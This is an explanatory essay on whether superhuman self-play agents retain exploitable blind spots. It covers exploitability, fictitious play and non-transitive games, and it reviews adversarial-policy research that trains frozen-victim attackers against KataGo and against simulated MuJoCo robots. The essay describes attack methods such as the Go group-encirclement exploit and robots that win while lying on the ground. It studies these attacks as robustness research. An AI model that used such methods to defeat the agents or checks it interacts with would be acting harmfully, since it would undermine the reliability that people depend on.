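# Whether superhuman self-play agents must retain exploitable blind spots

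## What does it mean for a superhuman agent to have a blind spot?

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is stronger than any human professional. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The opponent plays Go badly, and a novice beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points (project website, under *Human games*).

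KataGo learned Go through self-play, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) improves by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Training shifts the agent towards the choices that led to wins, so the next copy is a slightly harder opponent, and the agent can improve without human teachers. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) credits self-play with taking programs past human performance in chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. Go programs usually add Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves from the current position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this combination of learning and search as the core of self-play in the style of AlphaGo, the program that beat human Go champions. The amount of search is usually measured in visits, meaning search steps per move. KataGo had 4,096 visits per move in the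 1,000 games above, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting.

"Superhuman" is a slightly awkward word for such a program, and the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disputes it on the grounds that strong human players can beat the strongest programs. The word is still usable if it means only that the agent beats the best humans in ordinary play, which describes its average-case performance over the opponents and positions it normally meets. Worst-case performance is the agent's result against the opponent most damaging to it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) observes that average-case performance has been improving rapidly across AI, while good worst-case performance remains an unsolved problem.

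### Measuring the worst case

Go and rock-paper-scissors are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation that can come up, and it may include randomness. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two further terms. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least a certain expected score, called the value of the game, against every opponent.

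Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes it as a subtraction:

exploitability = expected score of the best response − value of the game to the player using that response

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 a round. Always playing rock would gain 0 and always playing scissors would lose 0.1. Any mixture of moves gives a weighted average of these three results, so always playing paper is the best response. The value of the game is 0 because the two players are in identical positions, so this player's exploitability is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

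The same rock-lover could have an excellent record. In a club whose members all favour scissors, playing extra rock wins more than it loses, and nobody would suspect a problem from the results until a paper player joined. Conversely, choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this strategy only ties, on average, against someone who always plays rock. Low exploitability therefore limits a player's losses in the worst case, but is little guide to how heavily the player beats weak opponents.

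In Go, a win can be scored as 1 and a loss as 0. White receives compensation that includes half a point, so games have no draws and the novice's margins end in .5. Going first may still help or hurt, but if the players alternate colours, two perfect players would share the wins equally, and the value of the game is 0.5. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses this alternation to turn any turn-based game into a symmetric one. An adversary that wins 97% of such games scores 0.97, which is 0.47 above the value, so its opponent's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. Sampling error over 1,000 games moves that estimate by about 0.01 in either direction.

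Alternating the colours matters for this argument. If perfect play wins for Black, for example, an opponent who always takes Black and always wins hasn't shown that the agent is exploitable as White, because a perfect player would lose those games too.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The words "at least" are there because nobody knows the true best response to KataGo. Computing one exactly would require working through the entire game tree, and Timbers and colleagues estimate that Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead freeze the agent, so that it no longer learns, and train a second program to beat it. The frozen agent is called the victim, and the second program is called the adversary, or adversarial policy. The adversary makes only legal moves. Because the victim is frozen, it is just part of the adversary's environment, and training the adversary is an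 ordinary learning problem.

The best response, by definition, scores at least as well as any adversary, so an adversary's score is a lower bound on exploitability. That bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues tested their attack method in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Against agents trained by a standard learning algorithm, it recovered about 93% of the true figure in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, and about 97% in Liar's Dice. But against a very simple Texas hold'em player that calls every bet, it won 1.61 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game when 2.33 were available.

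The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows even more clearly that a failed attack does not prove an agent has no weaknesses. They trained an agent with the AlphaZero method, which is self-play with tree search, and then trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary beat an early version of the agent but failed against every version that had trained for at least twice as long. Yet the agent could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at any setting above level 5, so there were still ways to defeat it. Timbers and colleagues suspect that their adversary, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

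*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that learning a best response to a fixed opponent can, in the worst case, be harder than learning an equilibrium of the whole game. So when an attack fails, the victim may be robust, or the adversary may have got stuck during training, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

### Go has a perfect strategy in principle

In some games, any predictable player can be beaten. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays the same move loses every round to an opponent who picks the right reply, and the only defence is to randomise. If Go were like this, we would expect a program with fixed habits to have an opponent it cannot handle.

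Go is different because both players see the whole board, they move in turn, and chance plays no part. In such games, every position is a win for one side, a win for the other, or a draw, and in each case a fixed way of playing secures that outcome. This theorem is usually named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, show that many modern versions credit him with more than he proved, and they find the clear statement in a paper by László Kalmár from 1928/29.

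The modern argument for finite games labels each finished position with its winner, then works backwards one move at a time. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. (Zermelo did not argue this way himself. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by backward induction to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944.) Most Go rule sets include a superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, so games cannot go on forever and the labels eventually reach the empty board. Since the half point excludes draws, the empty board is a win for either Black or White.

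An agent that followed these labels would win every game with the winning colour. With the other colour it might lose to a perfect opponent, but it would still win at least half its games if the colours alternated, so its exploitability would be zero. It would not need to randomise. Any weakness in a Go program therefore comes from the program rather than the rules of Go. But the theorem doesn't help in building such an agent, because computing the labels for a full-sized board is far beyond any computer.

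The argument implies that exploitability can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Suppose that an agent always answers the same position with the same move, and that it errs in just one line of play while holding the winning colour. The best response steers into that line every time and wins with both colours, so the agent's exploitability reaches the maximum of 0.5. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns. They therefore suggest considering how much training it takes to learn the exploit, as well as how often the exploit wins.

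### Three readings of the claim

The claim that superhuman self-play agents must retain exploitable blind spots can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

1. Some strategy beats the agent.
2. Such a strategy is cheap to find, compared with the cost of training the agent.
3. Weaknesses of this kind remain after people try to repair them.

The easiest claim to accept is that a winning strategy against the agent exists. Wang and colleagues assume this before running any experiment, writing that the victim "must have weak spots" because optimal play in Go is intractable. This is surely right in practice, but it is also true of every human champion, and it would be true of a program whose only flaw was one sequence of moves that no one could find in a thousand years of computing.

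The claim that an adversary can find an exploit with little computation is much stronger, and could easily have turned out false. Wang and colleagues note that self-play will tend to find any exploit that is easy to discover, and the agent then learns to resist it. They therefore tracked how much computation their attack used as well as its win rate, and the adversary took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. An earlier attack on simulated robots, described by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), needed less than 3% as many training steps as the victims. The first percentage measures computation and the second measures training steps, and both are small only relative to the victim. 14% of KataGo's computation was still 2,223 days of work, or about six years, for one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. No natural threshold separates a little computation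 from a lot, so Tseng and colleagues treat robustness as a matter of degree, with an agent being more robust the more computation an adversary needs to defeat it.

The claim that repair will always fail is stronger still. A program can have a weakness that is easy to find and just as easy to fix, like an ordinary bug. A comment on the forum post about superhuman Go programs describes two possibilities. KataGo may have almost the right concepts, with one or two errors that further training could fix, or it may have so many errors that a new adversary can always find another exploit, however many the developers fix. Gleave and colleagues found that retraining a victim against one adversary protected it from that adversary but not from a new one, and Tseng and colleagues report the same pattern for repaired Go programs. These results are evidence against a quick fix, but they can't by themselves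 show that repair will always fail, because only a finite number of repairs have been tried. It also matters whether each new attack takes more effort than the last.

A blind spot here means a class of situations that an otherwise strong agent misjudges badly enough to lose, and that an opponent can bring about on purpose. A single freak position does not qualify, nor does a weakness that no opponent could steer towards. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack on KataGo that does qualify. The adversary gets the program to surround a group of stones, then surrounds the program's surrounding stones, and the program doesn't try to save them until it is too late. Tseng and colleagues usefully compare the agent with humans, asking whether it makes game-losing blunders that a human would not.

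### Exploiting a weakness or playing better

Beating KataGo is not in itself evidence of a blind spot, because the winner might just be better at Go. Training the winner with a fraction of KataGo's compute does not prove there is one either, since a more efficient training method could produce a stronger player that way. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a win an attack.

A blind spot can show up as non-transitive results. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, so one ranking covers every player. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If the adversary were simply stronger than KataGo, it should also beat the people KataGo beats. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats both professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

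The evidence that an amateur can beat this adversary is fairly informal. The novice was Tony Wang, an author of the paper, who played two games against it. *Human games* also notes that the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, so it had a wrong model of its human opponent. The team predicts that it would have lost even with a correct model, because it already does poorly against some other versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, and novice play beat it there as well. Wang's two games were so lopsided that it is hard to believe the adversary is a strong player.

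A cycle of results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would be weaker evidence of a blind spot on its own. Czarnecki and colleagues note that players of about equal skill often have lopsided records against particular rivals, because some styles counter others. The KataGo cycle is odd because it includes both a novice and a program stronger than every professional.

Non-transitivity can also keep self-play from making progress. Each round of training looks for a new version that beats the current one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this amounts to overall progress only if beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones, which fails in games with cycles. An agent that learned rock-paper-scissors this way could move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version every time without improving overall.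 Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. However, they place such long cycles among weak players and expect results to become more transitive as skill rises, so their account gives little reason to expect a cycle that includes a player as strong as KataGo.

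## Why were self-play, scale and tree search expected to remove weaknesses?

Before researchers attacked the strongest Go programs, there was good reason to expect such attacks to fail. Self-play resembles an older procedure that provably finds an unexploitable strategy. Training should penalize any mistake that a copy of the program can find, and search during the game should catch some of the mistakes that training missed. Studies of real games also suggested that rock-paper-scissors cycles occur mostly among weaker players.

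### Answering the average of past play

The older procedure is fictitious play, which George W. Brown described in a RAND Corporation report in 1949 and a book chapter in 1951. Two players repeat the same game. Each keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves, treats the proportions in it as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response. (Brown's players updated their tallies in turn. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that later work almost always has them update at the same time.)

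The table uses rock-paper-scissors to show why the tally matters. It compares a learner that plays the best reply to its latest copy with one that plays the best reply to the average of all its past copies. Both start with rock, and when moves tie, they pick the one they have played least.

| Round | Answering the latest copy | Answering the average | Tally of the averaging learner (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of that mix |
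|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | rock | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | paper | rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | scissors | rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
| 10 | rock | paper | 4, 3, 3 | 1/10 |

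In round 4, for example, the averaging learner responds to a tally of one rock and two papers. Rock would score −2 against that tally, while paper and scissors would each score +1, and the tie goes to scissors. The learner keeps cycling through the moves, but its tally approaches an even split, and after 1,000 rounds a best response gains only 0.001 a round against the mix. The learner that answers its latest copy never improves, because the right reply beats its current move every time.

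However, only the average becomes safe. The averaging learner's next move is still predictable even in round 1,000, so a player who wants the guarantee has to draw moves at random from the whole tally.

The learner that answers its latest copy also plays each move a third of the time in the long run, but this matches the equilibrium only because of the game's particular payoffs. If rock earned 2 points for beating scissors, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The learner would still cycle through the moves equally, and always playing rock would gain an average of a third of a point per round against its equal mix, however long it trained.

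Brown conjectured that his procedure works generally, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that it does for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof tracks the most the first player could win per round against the second player's tally and the least the second player could concede per round against the first player's. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so the procedure works if the gap between them closes. If every move is a best response at some point in a long stretch of play, no move can get far ahead of the rest, which limits the gap. If some move is never a best response during that stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, and the proof can assume the result for smaller games. The result does not extend to every non-zero-sum game. Berger recounts that Lloyd Shapley later found one, with three moves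 a side, in which the tallies never settle.

Brown's version needs a table with a row for every complete strategy, which is impractical for long games. In 2015 Johannes Heinrich and colleagues extended the procedure to game trees and, according to *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), proved that it still converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They also introduced fictitious self-play, a machine-learning approximation. Heinrich and David Silver explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) that it uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) to approximate the best response, and supervised learning (learning to imitate examples) to approximate the average. The best responses need not be exact, because an earlier generalisation of fictitious play has similar guarantees with approximate ones.

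Go looks easier still, because perfect play doesn't require randomising. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but that in games such as poker it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit. The intuition is that learning can work backwards from finished games, much as the proof that Go has a perfect strategy does.

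### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), is the model for KataGo's training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates the result of the game. These are the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their machinery. The network starts with random parameters, and the program then repeats a loop:

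1. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a good average value. On reaching a new position, the simulation takes the value network's estimate and adds it to the averages of the moves that led there.
2. The program chooses a move according to how many visits each one received. It does the same for the other side until the game ends.
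3. For every position in the game, training shifts the policy network towards the search's visit proportions, and the value network towards the actual result.
4. The next games use the updated network.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the value network's estimate of it. π lists the visit proportions and p lists the policy network's probabilities, so the middle term is smallest when the two match. The last term penalizes large parameters θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

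Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move works well and gives it 65 of 100 visits. Training then raises the network's probability from 10% towards 65%. The next search starts from this better estimate and uses its visits to look further ahead. Wang and colleagues therefore call the search a "policy improvement operator".

The same loop should remove weaknesses. If the value network rates a group of stones as safe when the opponent can capture it, the copy playing the other side will eventually try the capture and win. If the estimate for the losing side was 0.9 and the result is −1, the squared error is 3.61, compared with 0.01 if that side had won. Training lowers the estimate for such positions, later searches avoid them or defend the group, and the policy network learns the defence. The search also visits the attack more often because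 it works, so the program faces it more often until it stops working. AlphaZero also adds noise to the move probabilities during self-play, so the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

This argument had some practical support. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Silver described AlphaGo's "delusions", persistent holes in its evaluation that led to mistakes. His team collected 100 positions that showed the problem, and he came to believe the cure was to rely more fully on trial-and-error learning, which would correct its own errors. That was a reasonable lesson, but testing on known delusions couldn't show whether there were others that nobody had found.

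Scale should help too, because more games give copies of the agent more chances to find each other's mistakes. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. After eight hours of training in Go, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It later won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor. After so much play, any weakness that was easy to find ought to have come up. But these matches measure ordinary strength, and the opponents were not designed to search for AlphaZero's weaknesses.

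### Search as a second check

During a real game, the program still searches. Suppose the value network wrongly gives a move a 90% chance of winning. The search explores the replies and finds one that captures a large group. If the first ten visits returned 90% and the next thirty return 10%, the average falls to 30%, and the program turns to other moves. The value network can therefore misjudge the current position without the program losing, as long as it is right about the positions a few moves later.

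A search of the entire game tree would play perfectly without a network, so more search should bring a program closer to perfect play. Measurements of ordinary playing strength support this. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than the leading chess and shogi engines did. In the January 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues ranked KataGo without search among Europe's hundred best players, and judged it superhuman at 512 visits per move.

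However, the search still depends on the policy and value networks. The policy network determines which replies the search explores, so a winning reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may get no visits. And if the consequences of a mistake appear 40 moves later, beyond the end of the tree, the value network has to evaluate the positions in between and can misjudge them all in the same way. Search should work well against isolated errors, but less well against an error the network makes across a whole class of positions. How much it helped against real attacks is an empirical question.

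### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues offered a more general reason for optimism. They picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, or skill that a single ranking can capture, and width represents how much strategies at that height beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where many styles form such cycles, and narrows again towards perfect play.

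Part of the spinning-top picture, that Go contains enormous cycles of strategies, is a theorem. In the proof, each player uses its early stones to spell out an identity number on its own half of the board. Each then reads the other's number, looks up in a prearranged table who is supposed to win, and plays to produce that result, for example by resigning. This method can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including the cycle of 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, which is why Czarnecki and colleagues place these strategies in the middle of the spinning top.

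The narrowing towards the peak is a hypothesis supported by experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The agents used standard search algorithms with different depths and random seeds, and some were designed to lose. For each game, the researchers played all the agents against each other, computed the equilibrium mixture over the whole set, removed the agents in it as the first cluster, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster means many styles are needed to cover one level of skill. The clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. The payoffs from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, showed a similar shape across 900 agents, though the researchers caution that it reflects how AlphaStar was trained as much as the game itself.

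*JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using over 10,000 games from an online platform. Non-transitivity was much stronger in the middle of the rating range.

If the hypothesis holds for full-sized Go, early self-play may cycle through strategies that beat one another, but these cycles should shrink as the agent improves. Search helps by making even the agent's early versions stronger. A superhuman program should then lose mainly to opponents that are strong in general.

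This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In a simplified model, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the game into layers in which every strategy beats every strategy in the layers below, which would rule out a novice-level player that beats a champion. But they say that real games are less orderly. Their result for the clusters only guarantees that the best mixture from a higher cluster does at least as well as the best mixture from a lower one, so a single weak strategy can still beat a single strong one.

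The sample of agents is also a problem, since none of the search-based agents had trained to beat a particular opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* had already pointed out that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle we have only partly seen. Someone who has watched only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move and that the game is transitive. In the xiangqi records, both sides were presumably people trying to play well, so odd strategies aimed at one player's weakness would be rare.

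Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the required opponents, and they suggest that learning algorithms suffer more from non-transitivity than humans do. They simulated training by replacing old strategies with the weakest available one that beat the current population on average. In these runs, small populations cycled in every real-world game.

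### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence proofs depend on conditions that AlphaZero does not meet, most obviously averaging over earlier strategies. AlphaZero always plays against its latest network, much like the learner in the table that cycles forever. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best version so far and replaced it only when a new version won more than 55% of games against it, but this still compared the new version with only one predecessor. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) puts these methods in one framework, where they differ only in how much weight they give to earlier strategies. Fictitious play weights them all equally, while iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest.

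*Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) notes that updating the average strategy requires a pass through every situation a player can face, which is infeasible in Go. Neural approximations avoid that pass but learn slowly. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which each player chooses between two moves, *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that fictitious play converged in 200 iterations, while the neural version took more than 3,000.

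The lack of averaging may not matter much in Go, because perfect play does not require randomness. A more worrying condition is that training must visit every position often enough to learn its value. When a strong program plays against itself, the games stay within a narrow range of sensible positions, and the network has to extrapolate to all the others. An opponent willing to play badly can move the game into those other positions.

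The copies also share their mistakes. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the copy that could capture it has the same wrong estimate and is unlikely to try. Exploration noise helps when the capture takes one surprising move, but much less when it takes thirty moves that all look bad until the last. The argument that self-play punishes weaknesses therefore applies only to weaknesses that a copy is likely to find.

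The theory allows approximate best responses as long as they keep getting closer to exact ones. But a neural network learns through small changes to its parameters, and it can reach a point where no small change helps although a very different strategy would win. Two copies stuck at such a point are in a local equilibrium, which looks like success when judged only by self-play. An adversary that starts from random parameters can reach a very different strategy, which is one of the reasons Wang and colleagues give for starting that way.

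Sometimes small improvements never settle at an equilibrium. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a game in which one player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and their rewards are xy and −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. To increase their rewards fastest, the first player changes x in proportion to y, and the second changes y in proportion to −x. Together these changes rotate the point (x, y) around the equilibrium at a constant distance, so the players never get closer to the pair of choices that can't be exploited, even though each is always improving against the other's current choice.

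Balduzzi and colleagues gave a general account of such behaviour in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proving that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part, in which the result is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel out. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. Averaging each agent's margin over all three agents, with 0 against itself, gives ratings of 1, 0 and −1. In the transitive part, A therefore beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves the cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 points.

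Self-play works well on the transitive part of a game because it supplies opponents of matching strength, and an agent learns little from an opponent it always beats. On the cyclic part, beating the previous version is not evidence of progress. Balduzzi and colleagues say that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. They list chess and Go among the successes of self-play and associate cycles mainly with simultaneous moves or hidden information, so their analysis identifies a risk but doesn't show how large it is in Go.

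Experiments by Lanctot and colleagues show that agents can depend too heavily on the partners they trained with. They trained several pairs of agents in a simple laser-tag game on a grid, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between pairs. On the smallest map, the average combined reward fell from 30.44 with the original partner to 20.03 with a new one, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where the agents saw a smaller share of the map, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game and a path-finding game, the loss was at most about 2%, presumably because partners hardly needed to respond to each other.

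The losses are rather striking because the strangers were not trying to exploit anyone. They show that success against familiar opponents can be a poor guide to performance against unfamiliar ones. But laser tag differs greatly from Go. A tagged player lost no points, so the game was not zero-sum, and the agents had a limited field of view, while Go players see the whole board. We therefore cannot infer from this result whether a far larger training run on a fully visible board would have the same problem.

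### What an attack should find

The optimistic view was that a very strong program would play close to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues considered this plausible in advance for a professional-level Go program. An opponent could then exploit the program only by some small margin ε. If ε were 0.05 and the players alternated colours, even the best possible opponent would win at most 55% of games. This argument assumes that the program's play is partly random, because a single flaw can make a program with fixed replies maximally exploitable.

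In a more robust version of the optimistic view, a winning strategy exists, but finding it should take computation on something like the scale of the original training, because self-play would have found it if it took much less. The winner should also be a good Go player, since cycles are supposed to be rare near the top. Any success against the network alone should disappear once the program has a generous search budget, and weaknesses in less capable agents should be signs of immaturity.

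The sceptical view predicts that a modest training run against one frozen victim will produce an adversary that beats the victim in most games but loses to ordinary players. The adversary should win by reaching positions that almost never arise when the victim plays itself, and that the victim's value network confidently misjudges. Training the victim to be stronger in ordinary play may not help, because the extra games would mostly contain positions it already handles well.

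## What did the MuJoCo experiments show?

Gleave and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to beat self-play agents by training an opponent against each one. They used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and some of the trained opponents won while lying on the ground. The evidence is strongest in a game where one robot tries to run past another, and much weaker in sumo wrestling.

The work grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. For instance, adding carefully chosen noise to a picture of a panda can change an image classifier's answer. Researchers had already attacked reinforcement-learning agents this way, by altering the images the agents received. But in an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave pointed out that anyone who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings already has easier ways of breaking it. His team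 therefore let the attacker control only another body in the same world, as an ordinary opponent would. The attacker can change what the victim observes only by moving, and the simulator does not let limbs pass through each other.

### The games and the victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had built the games and trained the victims. Their robots come in two bodies, a humanoid with 17 motorised joints and a four-legged "ant" with 8. Each agent receives the positions of its opponent's joints along with information about its own body. Gleave and colleagues attacked victims in four games:

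| Game | Bodies | Who wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | humanoids | the runner if it reaches the finish line, otherwise the blocker | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | humanoids | the kicker if the ball goes between the posts, otherwise the goalie, provided it stays in its area | 3 kickers |
| Sumo Humans | humanoids | the player still standing after the other falls | 3 wrestlers |
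| Sumo Ants | ants | the player still standing after the other falls | 4 wrestlers |

The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps (rounds of observing and acting). For roughly the first tenth of training, they were rewarded for basic skills such as standing and walking. After that, their rewards depended only on the outcome of the game.

Each agent trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues had found that always using the latest version worked badly, because one side could get ahead early and the other would never recover. In a comparison of humanoid wrestlers trained in different ways, the agent that trained only against the latest version won 25% of its games against the others, while one that drew its opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%. For ant agents, drawing from the whole history worked best.

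Sampling old opponents makes the victims' training closer to fictitious play than AlphaZero's, so they are an interesting test. But each victim was a single network from one point in training, not an average of the networks from all points.

Bansal and colleagues also found that, after very long training, some agents did well against familiar types of opponent but poorly against opponents from runs with a different random seed. Training a pool of three agents against one another produced clearly better humanoid wrestlers but made little difference for ants.

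Some of the victims' weakness may come from the rewards used in training and not from self-play in general. In You Shall Not Pass, a successful blocker earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was on the ground, although the runner lost 1,000 points either way. A successful goalie got a 500-point bonus for finishing on its feet. Training therefore encouraged the victims' opponents to stay upright. The runner had presumably met early blockers that fell over by accident, but few that had learned to win while lying on the ground.

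### Turning two players into one

In a two-player game, the next state of the world depends on what both players do. Write *s* for the current state, *a* for the adversary's action, *b* for the victim's action, and T(s, a, b) for the probabilities of the possible next states. Once the attacker freezes the victim, its action always comes from the same policy π, so we can fold that policy into the rules of the world:

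T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

The new function depends only on the adversary's action, and the same substitution works for the rewards. The result is a single-player Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which one agent acts in a world whose rules stay the same. The adversary can learn how the runner reacts to a raised arm much as it learns how a body reacts to gravity. During self-play, by contrast, each player's learning keeps changing the problem the other has to solve.

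The adversary needs no access to the victim's parameters, only unlimited games against it. Gleave and colleagues assume the victim is frozen, meaning it no longer learns. They defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it so that further learning cannot introduce new faults.

They trained the adversaries with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Bansal and colleagues had used for the victims. After each batch of games, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of a game for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing, but no reward for standing, running or blocking.

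Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. This was between 1.5% and 2.9% of the victims' training. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim and kept the best, so the total for each victim was between 7% and 15%. They also tried 100 combinations of training settings beforehand. Even so, Gleave told Filan that the experiments could run on a desktop PC in under a day.

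### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without the two touching. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47% against the same runner.

The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend behaves similarly. It wriggles on the ground instead of trying to block the ball, and the kicker fails to kick properly or sometimes falls over. The adversary won more often against the median victim than any of the normal goalies did.

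Both games suit this kind of attack because the adversary wins by default if the victim malfunctions. Gleave's team tried kickers as adversaries in early experiments, but goalies seemed to work better. Gleave suspects an adversarial kicker exists but would be harder to train, since it would have to make the goalie fail and then get up and score.

In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in a stable position in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants.

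The sumo results also depend on a rule change. If a player fell before its opponent touched it, Bansal and colleagues counted the game as a draw, while Gleave and colleagues counted it as a win for the opponent. The change seems fair to the victims because training had penalized them 1,000 points for a draw as well as for a defeat, so they already had an incentive not to fall.

### Testing other explanations

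The victims also played against one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move its joints, which tested whether any strange opponent would have the same effect. Both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. The runner can evidently cope with an unfamiliar opponent on the ground, so the adversary must have found particular movements that make the runner fail. The result is less clear in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalies won between 30% and 50% of games.

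Alternatively, the adversary may have just been in the way, or been a better blocker than it looked. To test this, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant, typical starting value and changed nothing else about the runner. The table gives the blocker's win rate against the ordinary runner and against this "masked" one.

| Blocker | Against the ordinary runner | Against the masked runner |
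|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

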